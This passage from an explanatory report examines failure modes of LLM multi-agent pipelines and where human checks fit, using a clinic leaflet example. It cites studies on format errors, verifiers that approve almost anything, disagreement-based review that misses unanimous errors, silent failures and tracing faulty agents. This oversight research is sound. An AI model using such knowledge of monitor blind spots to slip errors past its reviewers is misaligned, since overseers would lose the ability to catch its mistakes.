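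Sometimes a pipeline fails because a reply is badly formatted. *MASLab* (2025) examined AgentVerse, a system in which one step must list a set number of agents in a fixed layout. With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, format errors accounted for 53% of failures on a general knowledge test, 57% on a math test, and about 22% on a science test, though the science results add up to 102%. If the clinic's new instructions change how an inspector lays out its report, the writer or the code that reads the report may stop working.

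A change that improves results with one model can also worsen them with another. Kim, Gu and colleagues replaced a strong coordinator with a weaker one while keeping strong agents under it. On web research, this raised the success rate of a team of Claude models from 32% to 42%, but mixing strong and weak models under a coordinator lowered the scores of OpenAI's and Google's teams.

A pipeline's results depend on its settings as well as its models. Jamshidi's system switches off an agent when the agent's hallucination rate passes a limit. Raising the limit from 0.2 to 0.4 increased the system's hallucination rate from 7.2% to 10.4%. Lowering it to 0.1 reduced hallucination to 6.1% but cut accuracy from 86.7% to 84.1%, because the system switched off more agents.

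Hu and colleagues saw a larger effect on school math. Ministral solved 90.7% of the problems with one answer but 74.7% with three votes. They suspect the temperature, which was zero for the single answer and 0.7 for the votes. A higher temperature makes a model choose less likely tokens more often. Each vote also had a third of the single answer's token limit, so some of the working may have been cut short.

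The wording of an instruction can make a check useless. Hu and colleagues asked Llama to give one reason why its answer might be wrong and then decide whether to change or keep it. The model changed all 127 of its unanimous answers, including the 66 that were right. This may have been a response to the criticism or to the prompt's format, and the experiment can't separate these explanations. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) warns of the opposite failure, in which a verifier told only to check whether a text is good will approve almost anything.

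The clinic therefore needs to retest the whole pipeline after changing one module, and each retest adds to the cost of control. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) argues more generally that interactions between agents can make an agent's existing faults more common and create new ones that no agent has alone.

### Stepping in between stages

*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) matches each of Cemri and colleagues' three groups of failures with a place for human checks: the instructions given to each agent, the handovers between agents, and the criteria for accepting the final result. In the leaflet pipeline, a pharmacist could approve the inspectors' checklist, check the list of errors before the writer revises, and review the winning leaflet. The checklist needs approval again only when it changes, but the other two checks take time for every leaflet.

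To save time, the pipeline could call the pharmacist only when something seems wrong. Anthropic recommends limiting the number of loops between a writer and a verifier, then sending the text to a person or releasing the best attempt with a warning. This handles cases where the verifier keeps rejecting the text, but it doesn't catch a false claim that the verifier accepts.

Hu and colleagues' results suggest that a review based on disagreement would miss many errors. With Llama, a person who reviewed only the 74 of 300 questions on which all three votes differed would catch about 62 of the 179 wrong answers, or 35%. Reviewing all 173 questions without a unanimous vote would catch 66%, but 61 of the 127 unreviewed answers would still be wrong. A stronger model would make fewer errors, but the votes could still be unanimous on some of them.

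A pipeline may fail without warning. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for multi-agent systems, found that faulty runs often finish without an error message. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting pipeline that produced a confident probability even though no later stage had checked whether the earlier evidence had any substance. A person who saw only the final number would have had little reason to step in. Checking a random sample of the texts that agents agreed on or approved would at least show how often such failures get through.

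### Finding out who made the mistake

A log records what each agent wrote, but it doesn't show which mistake caused the failure. Several agents may have made errors, and a later agent could have corrected some of them. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* defines the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Finding it requires judging how the rest of the run would have gone if a given mistake had been corrected.

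The study collected failures from 127 multi-agent systems and asked language models to identify the agent and step responsible for each one. Some methods gave the model the whole log at once, while others had it check each step in turn or repeatedly narrow the log to the half it judged to contain the error. The highest accuracy was 53.5% for the agent but only 14.2% for the step. On logs from a more mature, hand-built system, the highest accuracy for the step was 8.8%.

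Those tests used models from 2024 and early 2025. The best model in the later AgentHallu tests was better at finding the faulty step, although the two collections contain different failures. *MAESTRO* found that automatic judges can also disagree about the cause of a failure when given the same final response and the correct answer. *DCFA* (2026) still calls understanding how these systems go wrong a critical research gap.

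People can do this work, but it is slow. Three experts spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours labeling the 184 failures, or about 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. At the pharmacist's rate of $60 an hour, tracing one such failure would cost about $27, more than 200 times the model cost assumed for one leaflet. A twelve-call leaflet would be quicker to trace than these logs, some of which require the reader to revisit websites the agents used. The clinic could shorten the search further by having code save each draft with the errors reported and the changes made, so the pharmacist could see where a wrong dose first appeared.
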